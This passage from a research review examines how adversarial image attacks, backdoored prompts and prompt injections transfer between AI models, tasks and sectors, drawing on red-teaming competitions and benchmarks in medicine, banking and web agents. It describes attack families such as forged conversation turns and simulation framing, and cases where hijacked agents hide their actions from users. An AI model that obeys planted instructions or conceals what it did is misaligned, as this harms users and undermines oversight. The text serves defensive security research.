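| Same design, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, both from scratch | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different designs, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different designs, both from scratch | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different designs, only the target pretrained | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

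In the retinal task, attacks transferred far better with pretraining on ImageNet. An attacker with a pretrained surrogate of the same design as the target completely reversed the target's ranking, and one with a pretrained surrogate of a different design still cut the target's AUC to 0.24. When the surrogate had a different design and no pretraining, the same kind of target kept an AUC of 0.86. ImageNet is the usual starting point for medical image models, so attackers would not find it hard to guess.

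For chest X-rays the effect was smaller, and for tissue it reversed, with more transfer between models trained from scratch. The effect was larger where pretraining helped the models more. Pretraining raised the clean score by 0.08 for the retina, by 0.03 for X-rays and not at all for tissue. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that models that benefit a lot from pretraining also keep much of what they learned in it, so they draw similar boundaries between healthy and diseased. Their gradients would then be better aligned, although the researchers did not measure the angles. Identical starting values cannot fully explain the increase in transfer, because it also occurred between models with different designs. Three specialties are too few to establish the relationship firmly, but developers could check for it in their own models.

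Each of these attacks stayed within one specialty. The study did not test an alteration made for retinal images on an X-ray model. The models for the different specialties had all been trained first on everyday photographs.

### Newer medical models

Since then, many developers have moved to *foundation models*, large models that others adapt to particular tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven that turn pictures of tissue into lists of numbers, which a small classifier then uses to identify the tissue. They computed one fixed pattern on UNI2-h, one of the seven, using 900 images and about 13 minutes on one computer. It cut UNI2-h's accuracy to 12%, roughly what guessing among nine tissue types would give. Without any adjustment, the same pattern cut Virchow2's accuracy from 97% to 26% and Prov-GigaPath's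 from 96% to 49%. Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect.

This is much stronger transfer than Hirano and colleagues found between older medical models. The attack could make fairly large changes, up to 20 levels out of 255 per pixel, but the models are also more alike. All seven are vision transformers, and they come from only four developers. The pattern also attacks the features rather than the small final classifier, so it does not depend on how a hospital trained that classifier. On slides from a different collection, the drop in accuracy was much smaller, at about 20%.

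The researchers also had to keep the pattern from fitting UNI2-h too closely, so they randomly hid parts of it and ignored part of the model's internal calculation while computing it. Without these steps, the attack did more harm to UNI2-h and less to the other six models. A surrogate with a highly variable loss causes much the same problem. Computing the pattern on several models in turn spread the damage more evenly over models outside the group, but reduced its effect on each model inside it.

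An attack that carries over from general-purpose models to medical ones comes closer to crossing fields. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used four versions of CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with captions, to design changes to 1,000 medical images. They altered only the background, away from the part a doctor would examine. They then showed the images to models that write diagnoses, and an AI judge scored how far each diagnosis had become wrong but still plausible. Higher scores mean a more successful attack. The attack scored 0.79 and 0.75 on two general models and 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision, a specialised medical model. On another medical model, MedVLM-R1, it scored only 0.39, below its 0.46 on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

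The attacker here used non-medical surrogate models and did not use the target model or its answers. The two medical models scored very differently, which suggests that specialising in medicine does not determine whether such an attack works. However, the scores are a judge's ratings, so they cannot be compared with the success rates in the other studies.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents a single perturbation meant to work on new images, datasets, tasks and CLIP models all at once, which it calls "super transferability". Several medical models share CLIP's design, so they are plausible targets for such attacks.

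Backdoors can also move between models of this type. A hospital can adapt such a model by tuning only a *learned prompt*, a short set of numbers placed in front of the names of the diagnoses. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) trained prompts that behave normally until an image contains a hidden trigger, then moved the prompt and its trigger, unchanged, to another medical model. A backdoor moved from MedCLIP, a model for chest X-rays, to BioMedCLIP, which learned from many kinds of medical image, did less than 10 percentage points worse than one made directly on BioMedCLIP. The loss was far larger in the other direction.

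Transfer between two models for tissue slides depended on the dataset. On one dataset it was almost complete, but the prompt taken from the other model also made the model considerably less accurate on ordinary images. A hospital that tested the prompt before using it might therefore reject it for poor performance without suspecting a backdoor. Like the pathology pattern, these attacks transferred between models within a specialty but not beyond it.

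A larger study from the same year, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), is weaker evidence about medicine than its size suggests, because its models were trained only on ImageNet and not on the medical tasks. The study ran 3,500 combinations of seven image models, seven attacks, four medical datasets and five limits on how much an image could be altered. Attacks transferred between vision transformers more than 91% of the time, and raising the limit 16-fold hardly changed the success rate. Curl and colleagues conclude that the strength of an alteration and its success are largely unrelated. A simpler explanation is that the models misclassified many of the images before they were altered, and the study counted these errors as successful attacks.

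### When private data breaks the attack

Hospitals often have images that nobody outside can obtain, which might protect their models. Bortsova and colleagues tested this by splitting each public dataset into two halves with no patients in common. They trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other, both from scratch and with the same design. For tissue slides, the target's AUC under attack was 0.67, compared with 0.41 when both models were trained on the same data. For retinal images, it rose from 0.44 to 0.56, and to 0.75 when the attacker had only half as many images. Different data helped the defender even though both halves came from the same source. A hospital's own images, from its own scanners and patients, would differ more from the attacker's and might help more, but the researchers did not test this.

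When the designs also differed, separate data added little for X-rays and tissue, where the change of design had already blocked most of the attack. Separate data still helped in the retinal task, raising the score from 0.55 to 0.66.

The researchers then tried a case closer to that of a small hospital, with a target model trained on about 4,000 retinal images, 4,000 X-rays or 15,000 tissue images. The attacker had about ten times as many images, none from the hospital, and used the same design and the same type of starting point.

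| Target trained on a small private dataset | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| From scratch, under attack | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Pretrained, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Pretrained, under attack | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The attacks had almost no effect on the models trained from scratch, but two of those models were not much better than guessing beforehand. Only the tissue model was both useful and hard to attack. The pretrained retinal model was useful but failed under attack because it started from a public model, even though the attacker had never seen its private training images.

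Attacks thus seem to transfer through shared pretraining when the finished model still depends heavily on it and the attacker starts from the same pretrained model. Private data prevents this most reliably when the model learned mainly from that data. Training only a small final classifier on private images probably gives less protection, because an attack like the one on UNI2-h damages the features before they reach the classifier. Private data also doesn't protect against an attacker who has the model itself, as in the experiments with everyday photographs.

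Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of medical systems at risk of attack consider unusual designs, private data and training from scratch, provided that performance does not suffer much. Training from scratch would not lower the tissue model's score, but it would lower the small retinal model's from 0.88 to 0.61, which is too low for clinical use. A developer can find out which case applies by training the model with and without pretraining and attacking each version with a surrogate built only from public parts. This tests only the model, and a finished product, such as a commercial car, includes other software that may change the result.

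## One prompt injection tried on many agents and tasks

Prompt injection is probably the attack most likely to carry over between sectors, because a hospital's assistant and a bank's assistant take in text in the same way. In two large public competitions, people attacked AI agents doing many different jobs, and some of their attacks worked on several models and tasks with hardly any changes. The results give much more evidence about moving an attack to another model than to another task.

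### Why the weakness does not depend on the task

When a doctor asks an AI assistant to summarise a referral letter, the software around the model joins the operator's rules, the doctor's request and the letter into one text, with markers showing where each part begins. The model then predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. If it writes a command for a tool, such as an email program, the software runs the tool.

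The markers are text too. Developers train the model on examples to follow the operator and the user and to treat the letter as material to work on, but no separate mechanism enforces this. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database its commands and its data separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate input for data. If a sentence in the letter looks enough like a request from the doctor, the model may act on it. The same is true of a sentence in an invoice or a job application.

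*CounterSteer* (2026) provides some evidence for this account. It replayed attacks from an earlier public challenge on two unrelated models. Attacks that forged part of the conversation, such as a message from the user or a command to a tool, worked 10–30% of the time and made up at least 90% of all successes on both models. Attacks that disguised their wording to get past a detector worked about 0.4% of the time. When an attack succeeded, the model's written reasoning described the planted request as coming from the user or the operator.

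The weakness is therefore general, but how often an attack works can still vary. Developers may train some models better than others to ignore planted instructions, and the training may cover some kinds of material more thoroughly.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran both competitions on its website, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants won money by making agents misbehave in simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

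| | First competition (spring 2025) | Second competition (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Kinds of attack | direct and indirect | indirect only |

The first competition's scenarios came from many lines of work. One agent was a medical clerk that could look up 100 patients but had to keep each patient's records from the others. Another sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and participants had to make it charge $350. In a third, the participant played a job applicant who could write one field of a résumé and tried to get a hiring assistant to score the résumé at least 8 out of 10.

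Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the participant talked to the agent as its user. Both rates are higher than the 3.4% in the table because Zou and colleagues divide by user sessions, and a session could presumably include several attempts. The two kinds of attack also involved different tasks, at least in the published examples. The clerk and the insulin seller faced direct attacks, and the hiring assistant faced an indirect one. But the gap was large for every type of violation attempted with both kinds of attack. For forbidden actions, such as deleting a user's calendar, indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%.

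In the second competition, participants could write only one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done. For example, when a user asks which emails are urgent, the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13. A model's general ability poorly predicted its resistance to attack. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about as well as Gemini on a test of hard science questions, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

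### Templates that work on many tasks

Some participants found a *template*, a text they could reuse by changing only a sentence or a few words. In the first competition, one template had a gap for the harmful task. It produced violations in 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on two models from other developers, Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. All four models are now old. The percentages are shares of behaviours, so a single attempt may be much less likely to work.

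To find templates in the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to group successful attacks with very similar wording. They found five families that covered at least three scenarios each:

| What the attack does | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Imitates a formal document that replaces the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
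| Uses layout to make planted rules look like top priority | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Gives the model invented ethical settings | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Begins with harmless material, then adds commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

The largest family of attacks is the best evidence in either competition that one injection can work on many tasks. It succeeded in about half of the scenarios and against models from several developers. The researchers attribute this to something the models' training has in common.

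However, it did not succeed in every scenario on every model. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, and 63 attacks can cover at most a third of them. The participant may have failed on some of the others, or may never have tried them.

A template that works in 21 scenarios may still fail most of the time in each of them. The number of failed attempts for this family is unknown. The closest available figure is for all attempts that presented the task as a simulation, game or fiction. Of these 9,263 attempts, 3.7% succeeded, only slightly more than the 3.2% for attempts of every kind.

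### From strong models to weak ones

After the second competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked on each of the others 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on other models rarely worked on Opus. The success rate was 0% for attacks from Qwen3 VL, an open model by Alibaba, 1–5% for those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, and above 10% only for those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same family as Opus.

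The first competition showed a similar pattern, and so does *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The size of the effect varies a lot. Zou put the share of attacks that work on other models at 15–50% in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the first competition.

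Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that beats a well-trained model must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions. They may be right, but the choice of scenarios could also produce part of the pattern. Participants broke Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, probably the easier ones. Suppose attacks on a weak model succeed 80% of the time in easy scenarios and 20% of the time in hard ones, while attacks on a strong model succeed only in easy scenarios. Then 80% of the attacks that beat the strong model also work on the weak one. If attacks on a third model succeed equally often in both kinds of scenario, only 50% of the attacks that beat it work on the weak model, even if they are just as well written.

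Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* by trying the same attacks on every model. They tested agents on existing copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They paired each of 18 ordinary tasks with 35 planted texts and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked on a planted button or link. Of the 630 combinations, 80 worked on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1. Transfer looks very one-sided, since 89% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5.

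Both percentages describe the same 71 attacks, which worked on both models:

71 / 80 = 89%, and 71 / 273 = 26%.

The second figure could not have exceeded 80 / 273, or 29%, however similar the two models were. One-way transfer is therefore largely to be expected whenever one model is easier to attack than another. The number of attacks that worked on both models is more informative. If the two models had failed independently, about 35 of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 would also have worked on DeepSeek-R1. The actual number was twice that, so the models do share weaknesses, or at least the same tasks are difficult for both.

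A low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model is well defended. Only 17% of the attacks worked on Llama 4 Maverick, but it completed just 22% of the ordinary tasks. Attacks that worked on it carried over to the other models 57–78% of the time.

An attacker who can beat the strongest model can thus expect to beat many weaker ones. Attacks that work on a weaker model are less likely to work on a stronger one, but an attacker can improve. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write injections against GPT-5.6 Terra. Within ten attempts, it succeeded 45.0% of the time on Terra but only 7.3% on the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate on Terra had been about as low when training began, at 6.1%, so more training might have helped against Sol too, but the researchers could not afford to try.

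Jailbreaks made on an open model sometimes work on a closed one without adaptation. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that 28 of 40 such jailbreaks worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash by a loose standard of success, and 9 by a stricter one.

### The newest models

The best models have become much harder to hijack since the competitions. Gray Swan now collects attacks from repeated rounds and measures how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) give the results Anthropic published in the summer. Two news reports, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*,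 give results for newer models from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

These rates are not comparable with the 0.5–8.5% in the second competition, which counted every attempt separately, including clumsy ones. The closest comparison is the success rate for single tries of attacks that had already worked somewhere, which was 2.5% against Opus 4.5 in the reruns and 0.2% against Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test. The attacks and scenarios differed between the two, so the actual improvement may be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

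A low attack success rate on collected attacks also doesn't show how well a model will resist new ones. Gray Swan passes attack data to the developers, who may train their models to resist similar attacks. VentureBeat compared what four developers publish about their own tests and found that the tests differ.

Some models are now much easier to attack than others. An attacker is about 40 times as likely to succeed against Nemotron, an open model by Nvidia, as against Gemini 4 Argon. A clinic and a bank whose assistants have the same kind of weakness could therefore face very different risks if they chose different models.

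### The same model in different jobs

Even a single model can be hard to hijack in one job and easy in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it used a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a browser, again without extra safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93% against 3.7%. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a test with compliance documents, injections worked 10.7% of the time overall against Sonnet 5. Four kinds of injection worked at most 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked much more often.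 A hospital therefore can't rely on a model's general ranking to predict how it will handle injections in medical notes.

The most successful strategies also differed. Dziemian and colleagues ranked 27 strategies separately for agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen. Only one strategy, attaching a harmful command to a harmless one, was in the top three for all three types of agent. The harmful goals differed between the settings, so the best ways to reach them presumably differed too. But across all settings combined, most strategies succeeded between 3% and 4.3% of the time, so small differences may have decided some of the rankings.

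*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, also found that success varied substantially between tasks. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker that moved from Terra to Sol succeeded 16.7% of the time on tasks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but 3.3% of the time on shopping and 2.5% on everyday errands.

Small changes to the planted text can make up for some of this. Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to a fifth of it to mention the task, for example by replacing "the content" with "the meeting details". Successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar site, and from 14 to 35 on the food delivery site. The samples are small, and GPT-5 had only one extra success on the calendar site and none on the other. Still, an attacker who knows what the agent is likely to be doing seems to have a real advantage.

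Knowledge of the subject can help an attacker in the same way. One participant in the first competition told the agent selling insulin that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, and the agent charged ten times the price. The automatic judges accepted this as a successful attack, but Zou and colleagues later called it a false positive because the agent had to break the rule knowingly for the attack to count. The trick depends on how insulin is sold, so a participant could not have reused it on the hiring assistant.

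### Payment attacks that mostly did not carry over

A test of payment agents found much less transfer than the competitions did. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people talked to a simulated bank's agent and tried to make it send them money. Uchibeke replayed them on 14 recent models from eight developers. At the three middle levels of difficulty, the agent could pay only recipients on a short list, and an attack succeeded if the money went to anybody else. The 2,809 attacks at these levels had the following reach:

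| Models that the attack beat | Attacks, last message only | Attacks, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,799 | 2,736 |
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

Most of these attacks had never worked, whereas Dziemian and colleagues reran only successful ones, so a fairer comparison leaves out the failures. The right-hand column contains 130 successes, each of which could have carried over to 13 other models. The same attack worked in about 160 of those 1,690 cases, or 9%. In the second competition's reruns, attacks worked far more often than that on most of the models.

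Several differences between the two tests could explain this. The payment attacks were direct, and direct attacks also did worse in the first competition. The payment test used newer models and a very clear rule about recipients. People had written its attacks for one live agent, and nobody adapted them to the others. Uchibeke founded the company behind a payment check that the study evaluates, but these counts come from runs without that check.

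In eight of the contest's 1,128 sessions, people forged a record to make it look as if the agent had already verified the recipient. These attacks produced 111 of the 130 successes. Together they worked on seven of the 14 models, although no individual attack worked on more than five. This fits the results in *CounterSteer*, where forged parts of the conversation also carried over best. Because so many of the successes came from these eight sessions, the evidence on payments comes largely from one method and a few people.

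### From scenarios to sectors

Neither competition directly tested whether a finished attack carries over from one sector to another. The reruns used different models but kept each attack in its original scenario. For example, an attack on the calendar assistant was tried on other models with the same calendar, but not on a task involving a résumé.

The families of similar attacks cross scenarios, but people adapted them by hand. A participant could try a version, read the agent's answer and change the wording before submitting it for judgement. Success in 21 scenarios therefore reflects the participant's skill as much as the template. Someone with less skill or patience might have succeeded in far fewer scenarios with the same idea. One person supplied all 63 attacks in the largest family, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity across the competition.

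The scenarios were also simulated, and in many of them a language model or a prepared answer replaced the real calendar or shop. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools and had the lowest attack success rate, 2.51%, compared with 4.82% for agents that call tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that realism is part of the reason, perhaps because the models had seen similar material in safety training. If so, results from a simulated clinic or bank may overstate the risk in a real one.

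The organisers also gave participants much of what an attacker in a new sector would have to obtain. In the second competition, every participant had a place to insert the injection, saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which harmful action to aim for. The organisers had also asked for the model providers' filters to be off, and they paid prizes. The results therefore support the first of the five premises for carrying over, that systems elsewhere have the weakness. The organisers arranged for the other four to hold, at least in part.

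A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because Gray Swan already has the attacks and the simulated jobs. Researchers could take the attacks that worked in one scenario, change only the harmful action, and try each attack in all the other scenarios on the same model, recording failures as well as successes.

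## The same weakness tested in medicine, banking, hiring and driving

Published success rates for prompt injection range from 0% to more than 99%, but they are a poor basis for ranking sectors because tests in different sectors usually also use different models, tools and definitions of success. The best comparisons to start with come from platforms on which one team tested several kinds of work side by side.

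### Several kinds of work on one platform

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 50 real services, including Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce, and had agents do ordinary jobs in them across 14 domains. An AI attacker wrote text that could appear in an email or document, a tool's description, or a *skill* (a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task). The attacker could revise the text up to ten times for each harmful goal. A program then checked the simulated service to see whether, for example, money had left the account.

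The table shows how often indirect attacks succeeded against two of the eight agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Agent Development Kit running Gemini 3 Pro. It also shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Domain | Claude Code: attacks | Claude Code: ordinary tasks | Google's agent: attacks | Google's agent: ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
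| Programming | 56.0% | 98% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Medicine | 51.7% | 66% | 49.1% | 82% |
| Telecoms | 49.5% | 72% | 54.7% | 66% |
| Customer records | 40.6% | 82% | 69.9% | 86% |
| Office workflow | 35.8% | 70% | 65.9% | 89% |
| Law | 26.6% | 80% | 56.3% | 87% |
| Customer service | 23.4% | 78% | 75.1% | 91% |
| macOS | 20.4% | 75% | 34.6% | 61% |
| File systems | 17.6% | 79% | 59.5% | 87% |
| Travel | 11.7% | 57% | 84.2% | 99% |
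| Windows | 7.7% | 84% | 13.9% | 76% |
| Finance | 7.1% | 95% | 60.0% | 95% |
| Web browsing | 4.5% | 96% | 62.2% | 97% |
| Research | 0.0% | 100% | 16.2% | 100% |

Only some of these domains, such as medicine and finance, are sectors. Others, such as Windows, are kinds of software that any sector might use.

The two agents' weakest domains overlap only partly, which suggests that the domain does not largely decide the outcome. Programming ranks near the top for both agents and research near the bottom, but travel has the highest rate for Google's agent and only the tenth highest for Claude Code. Across the 14 domains, the rank correlation between the two agents is 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

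Part of the difference in travel may be due to ability. Claude Code completed only 57% of ordinary travel tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it could not reliably book or cancel anything. Ability cannot explain the result in finance, where Claude Code completed 95% of ordinary tasks and attacks succeeded only 7.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that agents resist attacks better in services such as PayPal and travel booking, and suggest that this is because these services are sensitive. Claude Code's figures fit this explanation, but those for Google's agent do not, because attacks on it succeeded more often in both finance and travel than its average of 55.7%.

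The difference between medicine and finance was more consistent across agents. Seven of the eight had a higher rate in medicine, by 1.6 to 44.6 percentage points. But all eight faced the same two sets of tasks, so the difference may only reflect easier goals or better-placed attacks in the medical set.

The software around the model also mattered, more in finance than in medicine. When the researchers moved GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's agent software to OpenClaw, a program that operates a computer for its user, and ran the same attacks, the rate in finance fell from 40.4% to 26.2%. In medicine it barely changed, from 47.2% to 48.2%, so the gap between the two domains tripled.

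Another possible cause is the mix of entry points. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 63.4% of the time on Google's agent, and attacks through emails, documents and other material in the environment 26.7%. Suppose that one domain had 80% of its attacks in tool descriptions and 20% in the environment, and another domain had the reverse. The expected rates would be

0.8 × 63.4% + 0.2 × 26.7% = 56%

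and

0.2 × 63.4% + 0.8 × 26.7% = 34%,

a difference of 22 points that has nothing to do with the subject of the work.

The benchmark also contains only attacks that had already succeeded against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. If the AI attacker had succeeded on 90% of medical goals and 30% of financial ones, the other 70% of financial goals would be left out of the benchmark, and finance would look more vulnerable than it is.

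### Moving the same attack

CAISI's staff ran a more direct test on an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments that researchers at ETH Zurich built for office work, travel, team messaging and banking. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tried them on the rest. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked when the testers applied them to the other three environments.

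This is good evidence that an attack method can carry over from office work to banking without anyone adapting it. It is weaker evidence about which kind of work is more vulnerable, because each environment has its own harmful goals. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, part of a public collection of AI tests, lists sending the attacker a payment as a goal in the banking environment, while one goal in travel is only to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. Pairing every ordinary task with every harmful goal also gives 560 combinations for office work and 384 for the other three environments together, so an average over all pairs mostly reflects office work.

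*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to changing only the agent's work. It keeps attacks separate from the test environments, so that the same attack can be run in several of them. In one pair of tests, agents did 114 tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit and 192 on a shopping site. The attacker had bought a banner or pop-up ad and put instructions in text that the agent read but a human visitor would not see. An attack succeeded if it sent the agent to the attacker's web address.

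| Attack | Model | Discussion site | Shopping site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | GPT-4o | 80.7% | 35.4% |
| Banner | GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 25.0% |
| Banner | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 40.6% |
| Pop-up | GPT-4o | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Pop-up | GPT-4o mini | 94.7% | 71.3% |
| Pop-up | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.5% | 42.7% |
| Both | GPT-4o | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| Both | GPT-4o mini | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 97.4% |

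Against GPT-4o, the banner worked more than twice as often on the discussion site as on the shopping site. The difference of 45 points, with a standard error of about 5, is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o was the easiest model to attack with a banner on the discussion site, but Claude was the easiest on the shopping site. A shop that chose Claude over GPT-4o based only on the discussion-site results would have chosen the model that was easier to attack with a banner on a shopping site.

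When both attacks were used together, most of the difference between the sites disappeared. Rates near 100% leave little room for a difference, but the result still suggests that the kind of work matters most when an attack is only moderately strong. These models are now old, and the same attacks might be more or less effective against a current one.

Even this comparison changes more than the subject, because the two sites also have different pages and user tasks. An agent that opens more pages, or reaches the banner earlier in a long page, has more chances to follow it. Boisvert and colleagues do not separate these effects.

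Their other comparison, between an airline's assistant and a retailer's, shows much bigger differences in how often attacks succeeded. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 2.7% at the airline and 39.1% at the retailer. But the airline's attacker was a customer asking for compensation they were not due, while the retailer's attacker controlled the product catalogue and wanted the user's personal details. The two agents also had different designs. The researchers use these figures to illustrate the effect of changing the threat model, although the sector changed as well.

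| Comparison | The same throughout | Different between kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 domains in DTap | Agent, procedure for writing attacks, type of scoring | Attack text, harmful goals, entry points, tools |
| Four environments in AgentDojo | Model, attack method | Harmful goals, tools, user tasks |
| Discussion and shopping sites in DoomArena | Model, attack, harmful goal | Web pages, user tasks |
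| Airline and retailer in DoomArena | Model | Attacker's position, harmful goal, agent's design, tools |

### Medical advice and medical images

Studies of a single sector usually cover its work in more detail, and medicine has several. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 12 consultations on three small commercial models. In the third of six turns, a program planted material in the patient's message. In some cases the material used the patient's details to make a bad treatment sound plausible, and in the most dangerous cases it cited invented studies and guidelines.

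The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. Two turns later, 75 of the 108 attacked conversations still contained the bad recommendation. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient all three times. In a small second test with a refined attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five tries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five.

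These rates are very high, but the attacker was unusually well placed. The second test assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it reached the model. An attacker who can run such code could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen directly, without fooling the model.

Attackers can get in more easily through images, because hospitals routinely receive scans from outside. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe images of 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They put the attacker's instruction to report a healthy organ either in the text sent with the image or in the image itself, sometimes in tiny or faint letters.

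| Model | Tumours missed, no attack | Tumours missed, under attack | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate leaves out most of the tumours that the models would have missed anyway. Counting every missed tumour would raise GPT-4o's figure from 67% to 89% and make Reka Core the weakest model.

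The attack's average success rate across the models ranged from 32% on ultrasound and endoscopy images to 61% on tissue slides. Each type of image came from three patients, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Making the text faint to hide it weakened the attack on some models. The share of tumours that Claude 3 Opus missed fell from 69% to 14%, but the share that GPT-4o missed changed little.

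In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put misleading text over 100 short surgical videos and asked four models about matters such as bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. The models answered correctly 65–80% of the time without the text, but only 16–50% of the time when it was on screen throughout. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50%, but only to 71% or 73% when the text appeared briefly at the start or the end.

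False text saying there was no bleeding made models miss real bleeding, and false text saying there was bleeding made them report it where there was none. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models also misjudged the colour, flow and amount of blood. An attacker would need to tamper with the connection between the camera and the model, which is harder than sending a hospital a scan.

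### Job applications

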